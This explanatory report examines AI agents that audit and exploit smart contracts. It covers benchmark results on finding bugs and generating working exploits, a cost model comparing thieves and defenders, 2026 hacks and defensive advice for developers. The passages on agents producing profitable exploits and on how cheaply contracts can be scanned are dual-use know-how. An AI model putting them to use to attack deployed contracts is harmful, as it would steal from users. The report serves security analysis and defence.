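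None of these tests includes a senior auditor working alone on the same code. Dedaub's list of bugs, like a contest's, combines the work of several people, so an agent that finds 60% of a team's bugs might match one of its members. Mansouri still says that AI can't audit a contract on its own. A bug hunter needs to find only one serious flaw, whereas an auditor has to find as many as possible in one project and then say whether it is ready to launch. Dedaub has a commercial reason to prefer that conclusion, but the distinction is sound, and a recall of 60% would be a poor basis for telling a customer to launch.

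Sherlock's *Web3 Audit Benchmark*, from February 2026, gives results for version 2.2 of the product that Mueller works on. An outside researcher judged 21 of its 38 reports on one project to be valid, a precision of 55%. GPT-5.2 had 4 valid reports out of 8, one of them a duplicate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1 out of 16. Sherlock's tool was therefore only slightly more precise than GPT-5.2, and its main advantage was the number of bugs it found. However, each general model had only one pass and was told to return between 8 and 20 findings, while Sherlock's system worked in several stages.

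The code came from a public contest in 2024, and Sherlock warned that the general models' training data might have included the results. The same doubt applies to Sherlock's own system, since Mueller had said that every audit and contest feeds back into it. Sherlock also didn't report recall, the share of the contest's listed bugs that the tool found, which would show how close it came to human reviewers. Sherlock (2026) gave neither recall nor precision when it announced a rebuilt version in May.

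### What people still do

Mueller expected people to keep the work of triage. Two accounts from late 2026 describe a wider job.

Trail of Bits, the firm that had given up on Codex in 2023, spent six months preparing to review Miden, a virtual machine that lets one computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly. Part of the code was in a new low-level language with almost no developer tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the auditors had AI agents build tools, including a code navigator, a decompiler that turns low-level instructions into readable ones, and a model of the machine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The auditors chose what to build and limited the decompiler to the part of the language it could translate correctly. The tools exposed several security problems, including an unchecked input that would have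 let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. The work in Lean produced 95 machine-checked proofs.

A proof is only as useful as the rule it proves. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying what the software should do and choosing the right assumptions. Their employer sells this kind of verification, but Anthropic's informed trials support their argument.

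The other account comes from the maintainer of radare2, a free program for taking software apart to see how it works. In October 2026 Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects sent the maintainer 372 bug reports, each with steps to reproduce the problem. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports no false positives among them. By contrast, Cecuro's *Five AI Agents Unanimously Confirmed a Security Vulnerability* (2026) claims that a general coding agent filed 93 findings in three live audit contests, none of them valid. Cecuro sells a rival product and the agent used an older model, but the type of bug probably matters too. Many of radare2's bugs crash the program, so the scanner could confirm them by running it, whereas a contract with flawed business logic usually runs without errors.

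AI had already separated real bugs from false ones in radare2, but the maintainer still had to decide which of the 372 bugs to fix first. Project policy was to fix and disclose known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. The proposed patches often needed rework because they treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left similar bugs nearby. With help from several AI agents, the maintainer fixed about 200 bugs in four days. Each bug also needed an impact assessment, a search for the change that introduced it and a written advisory. Following up a single report could uncover four more bugs, and the list grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that only a redesign would solve. The maintainer checked every new finding by hand.

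## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Mueller describes AI auditing from the defender's side, as a way to raise the baseline before a human audit and to spread expert skill. Both effects help a developer who runs the tool before release, but neither of his Sherlock interviews addresses thieves who run the same tools. His employer, Sherlock, did write in a post about a newer product that criminal hackers can also use increasingly capable AI to search for vulnerabilities. If AI spreads expert skill, thieves gain it too, and they need much less from the AI than developers do.

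### One bug is enough

An attacker needs only one serious bug, while a defender has to find them all. Suppose a contract has ten serious bugs, and a tool has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the contract launches with at least one serious bug 65% of the time. The best pipeline in Dedaub's test had a recall of 60% on Solidity code. At that rate, the chance of finding all ten is 0.6%.

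A thief who ran the first tool on the unreviewed code would almost certainly find a bug. But the thief usually arrives after the defender has fixed some bugs. If each run of the tool is also independent of earlier runs, the probability that the defender misses a given bug and the thief finds it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The thief's chance of finding a way in is then 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. If the defender runs the tool a second time before launch, that chance falls to about 9%.

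Some bugs are hard for every model, so tools often miss the same ones. When Peng and colleagues tested eight agents on 22 recent thefts, all eight missed the flaw in four cases, and only one agent found it in five more. Because of this overlap, a second run helps the defender less than it would if misses were random, but a thief with the same tool also finds less afterwards. The greater danger is that a contract can stay online for years, and a later, better model may find a bug that no tool could find at launch.

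### Who can afford to look

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, argued that the economics favor attackers too. They built an agent called A1, which looks for a flaw, writes an exploit and runs it on a copy of a blockchain as it stood around the time of a real theft. An attempt counts only if it makes a profit. With up to five tries per run, six models together reproduced 26 of 36 thefts, for simulated takings of $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from a single case.

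The two researchers then modelled a race in which both sides use the same tool. A scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, and each side has an even chance of reaching the bug first. A thief takes the contract's full value, V, while a defender earns a bounty of 10%. The expected profits per scan are:

Thief: 0.001 × V/2 − $3

Defender: 0.001 × 0.10 × V/2 − $3

The thief breaks even when V is $6,000 and the defender when V is $60,000. Between those values, only thieves have a financial reason to scan. A $100,000 theft also funds about 33,000 more scans, while the matching $10,000 bounty funds about 3,300.

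However, the defender in this model is a bounty hunter who searches other people's code. A project's own developers and users could lose all of V, so a scan is worth as much to them as to the thief. If the developers scan before launch, they don't have to race anyone, and their break-even value under the same assumptions falls to $3,000. The model is therefore a good argument against leaving security to bounty hunters, but only weak evidence that AI favors attackers in general. It also omits the cost of human triage, and including that would make defense look more expensive.

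In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the cost of searching for bugs, in a project run by Anthropic and the research training program MATS. They ran two agents on simulated copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new bugs, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's scans cost $3,476, or $1.22 each on average, which left a profit of $218. Two bugs in 2,849 contracts is close to the rate of one in 1,000 that Gervais and Zhou had assumed.

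That is a poor return for a criminal, but the researchers used only simple filters to choose targets. They also found that Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working exploit with about a third as much text as a model released six months earlier, so costs were falling quickly.

Developers may have every reason to scan their own code, but a contract whose developer has disappeared depends on strangers to protect the money in it. The researchers couldn't reach the developer of either of the two contracts. An anonymous white-hat hacker rescued the money at risk in one. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the other, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

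### Simulated thefts

The same team built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. The models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, so the results are more useful for contracts robbed after that data ended. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of those contracts, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million.

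Simulated revenue on these later thefts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the preceding year. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so the trend depends heavily on whether a model could exploit those two and how much it took from them. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of them, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many pools of money with the same weakness. The share of contracts exploited is a steadier measure of skill, and it rose from 2% to 56% within the year.

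EVMbench tests AI agents on both finding bugs and exploiting them. OpenAI reported an exploitation score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Peng and colleagues cite the benchmark's official paper as giving best scores of 72.2% for exploitation and 45.6% for detection. OpenAI's explanation for the gap is that an agent told to steal has a clear goal and keeps trying until the money is gone, whereas an agent told to audit sometimes stops after one finding. The two scores don't cover the same bugs, though, since the detection test has 120 and the exploitation test has a selected 24.

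Other tests give very different results, as the best scores show.

| Test | Finding the flaw | Exploiting it | Conditions for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | 45.6% | 72.2% | Selected audit bugs on a blank local blockchain |
| Recent thefts tested by Peng and colleagues | 65% | 0% | Copy of the real blockchain, no hints |
| SCONE-bench, thefts after training data ended | Not tested | 65% | Copy of the real blockchain, eight attempts, ample starting funds |
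| CyberChainBench | 37.5% | 43.7% | Copy of the real blockchain, flawed function named |

The zero comes from five agents that each had six hours per theft. The gap with SCONE-bench is likely due to how much help the agents got. Xiao and colleagues supplied a large balance, details of the target's holdings and a tool for finding the best trades, while Peng and colleagues' agents had to assemble the tokens for an attack themselves. Weaker models can't explain the gap, since one of the five agents used Opus 4.6, the successor to the model that scored 65%. A criminal can build tools like Xiao and colleagues' once and reuse them, so the zero is probably a poor guide to what a prepared attacker could do.

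*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested repair, where the defender's position looks worse. The best overall agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, wrote patches that stopped the original attack in 48% of cases, but only 23% both stopped it and let ordinary transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 99% of the attacks but kept the contract usable in only 1% of cases. Many owners can't install a patch, because 388 of the 541 robbed contracts in the collection had no mechanism for upgrading their code.

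All these thefts took place on private copies of blockchains, and none of the tests includes a model released after June 2026. The tests show what agents could do under particular conditions at least half a year ago, not what criminals have done with agents.

### Thefts in 2026

Two hacks in April 2026 took almost $600 million. In Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), the forensics firm TRM Labs judged that the attackers "appear to have used" AI to select targets and design exploits. Many believe the attackers had links to North Korea. The article also describes a leap in sophistication, but this is indirect evidence of AI use, since an experienced group with state backing can improve without it. The two hacks were probably those of Drift Protocol and KelpDAO, for which Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) lists losses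 of $285 million and $290 million. According to the same brief summary, the year's thefts increasingly resulted from stolen keys, deception of staff and failures in the bridges between blockchains, rather than from contract bugs, so AI may have helped with the April thefts without finding a flaw in any contract.

The number of attacks has risen more clearly than the losses. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* cites the security firm PeckShield's counts of 16 hacks in January, about 40 a month from April to June, and 50 in August. PeckShield counted 64 in November, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). Losses were $136 million in August, $6.48 billion in October and $268.8 million in November, so one bad month can hide any trend. If AI had made it worthwhile to search contracts that hold little money, one would expect more frequent and often smaller thefts,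 but the counts can't show that AI is the cause.

DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* cites security firms on other signs that attackers use AI. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken described identical exploit attempts hitting many contracts at once. Ordinary scripts can do that too, and Mueller was lecturing on automated exploitation in 2018. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn thought AI had probably assisted the $26 million theft from Truebit because it exploited a pricing flaw in code more than five years old, but nobody has confirmed this. Thieves have probably used the tools that auditors now use every day, but it is unknown how much of the year's losses those tools caused.

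### Is all of DeFi unsafe?

After the April hacks, Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded the auditing firm OpenZeppelin and left it in 2019, said all of DeFi was unsafe. Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reports that he had privately advised friends and family to withdraw even from long-established services such as Aave, MakerDAO and Compound. He called coding agents "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and argued that defenders must fix every bug while attackers need to find only one. OpenZeppelin said he did not speak for the company.

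Marc Zeller, founder of the Aave Chan Initiative, which works on the governance of Aave, called this "a moronic thing to say" and replied that less than 10% of DeFi's problems in the past year had come from the code itself. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reports figures from the security firm CertiK that also point away from code. Wallet breaches made up $207.6 million of that month's $268.2 million in losses, or 77%, though this covers all of crypto, not just DeFi. But Zeller's figure counts incidents rather than money, and it describes a year in which the tools were changing fast. If searching for code exploits has just become easier, their low share in the past offers limited reassurance.

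Aráoz answered that he had meant security broadly, including a service's settings, its economic design and how its staff protect keys, and that agents were superhuman at finding weaknesses in those too. The benchmarks don't support his claim about key protection, because A1 and SCONE-bench both excluded thefts that depended on stolen keys. Even for code, "superhuman" describes AI agents' speed and price better than their thoroughness, since in Dedaub's test all the agents together found fewer serious bugs than the human teams.

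His advice about the oldest services is harder to dismiss. Anyone who could break a contract that has held a fortune for years could have taken the money, so its survival is evidence that human searchers couldn't break it, but weaker evidence that AI can't. Even before the newest models, a thief used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer in November 2025.

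Stani Kulechov, who founded Aave, and Hayden Adams, who founded the exchange Uniswap, responded that defenders have the same AI. Both men have a large stake in people continuing to use DeFi. Their argument is still good for code that somebody maintains, because the developers see it first, know what it should do, and can search it repeatedly before any money is at risk. It is much weaker for old contracts that nobody watches or can change. AI probably favors defenders before launch, if they use it, and attackers on the large stock of code already deployed. Aráoz was too sweeping, but an investor can't easily tell which services have searched their code thoroughly.

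### What developers can do

Mueller's advice to run an AI review before the human audit applies to the period before launch. The arithmetic above is a reason to run the AI more than once. zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditor, recommends using different models where the risk justifies the cost. Using different models should help most when they miss different bugs.

A1 applies a strict form of the proof-of-concept tests that Mueller proposed, reporting only exploits that make money when run. This rule removes most false reports, but it would also discard a bug that lets someone freeze every user's savings without profiting. Confirming bugs also matters for bounty programs. According to zkSecurity, these programs are being flooded with AI-written reports, many of them duplicates or worthless, and some projects have closed theirs in response. The closures also shut out people who have found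 real bugs.

Others argue for auditing old contracts again. Urrutia told DL News that "'Audited once' is no longer a serious security model", and zkSecurity calls a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases. Both firms sell security reviews, and zkSecurity's claim goes too far, since the bugs fixed three years ago are still fixed. But an old audit was limited by the tools of its time. In June 2026 thieves twice drained Aztec Connect, a retired Ethereum service, of about $2.2 million within a few days. If a new audit finds a flaw in a contract the owner can't change, the auditor can at least warn users to take their money out.

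Ajayi and zkSecurity go further and recommend continuous review, in which agents keep testing a live system. Gervais and Zhou estimated that their best model had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attack if it began work as soon as the flaw appeared. The chance fell to 27% if it started a day later and 21% if it started a week later. Mueller doesn't recommend continuous review of live contracts in either interview, though his view that models improve several times a year is a good reason for it.

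Other measures limit the damage from bugs that every review misses. Uttam Singh of Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, called for time locks, which delay changes to a service so that people can object or leave, and for councils that can halt the service in an emergency. He also wanted automatic circuit breakers and limits on how quickly a service can list new assets. A halt works only if someone notices the attack in time, and whoever can halt a service can also abuse that power or lose the key that controls it.

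A thief who holds the right key can control even a flawless contract, so keys need their own protection. The stablecoin issuer StablR had three keys, any one of which could be used to create new coins. According to Gizmodo, an attacker who obtained one removed the legitimate operators, created about $13.5 million in unbacked coins and sold them for roughly $3 million. Requiring more signatures would have made this harder, but it doesn't always prevent theft. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes how Chainflip divided its key among 150 operators, required 100 of them to sign and replaced the key every three days. An attacker still took $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. Chainflip said it had found and fixed the vulnerability, but it hasn't published how the thief got the key.
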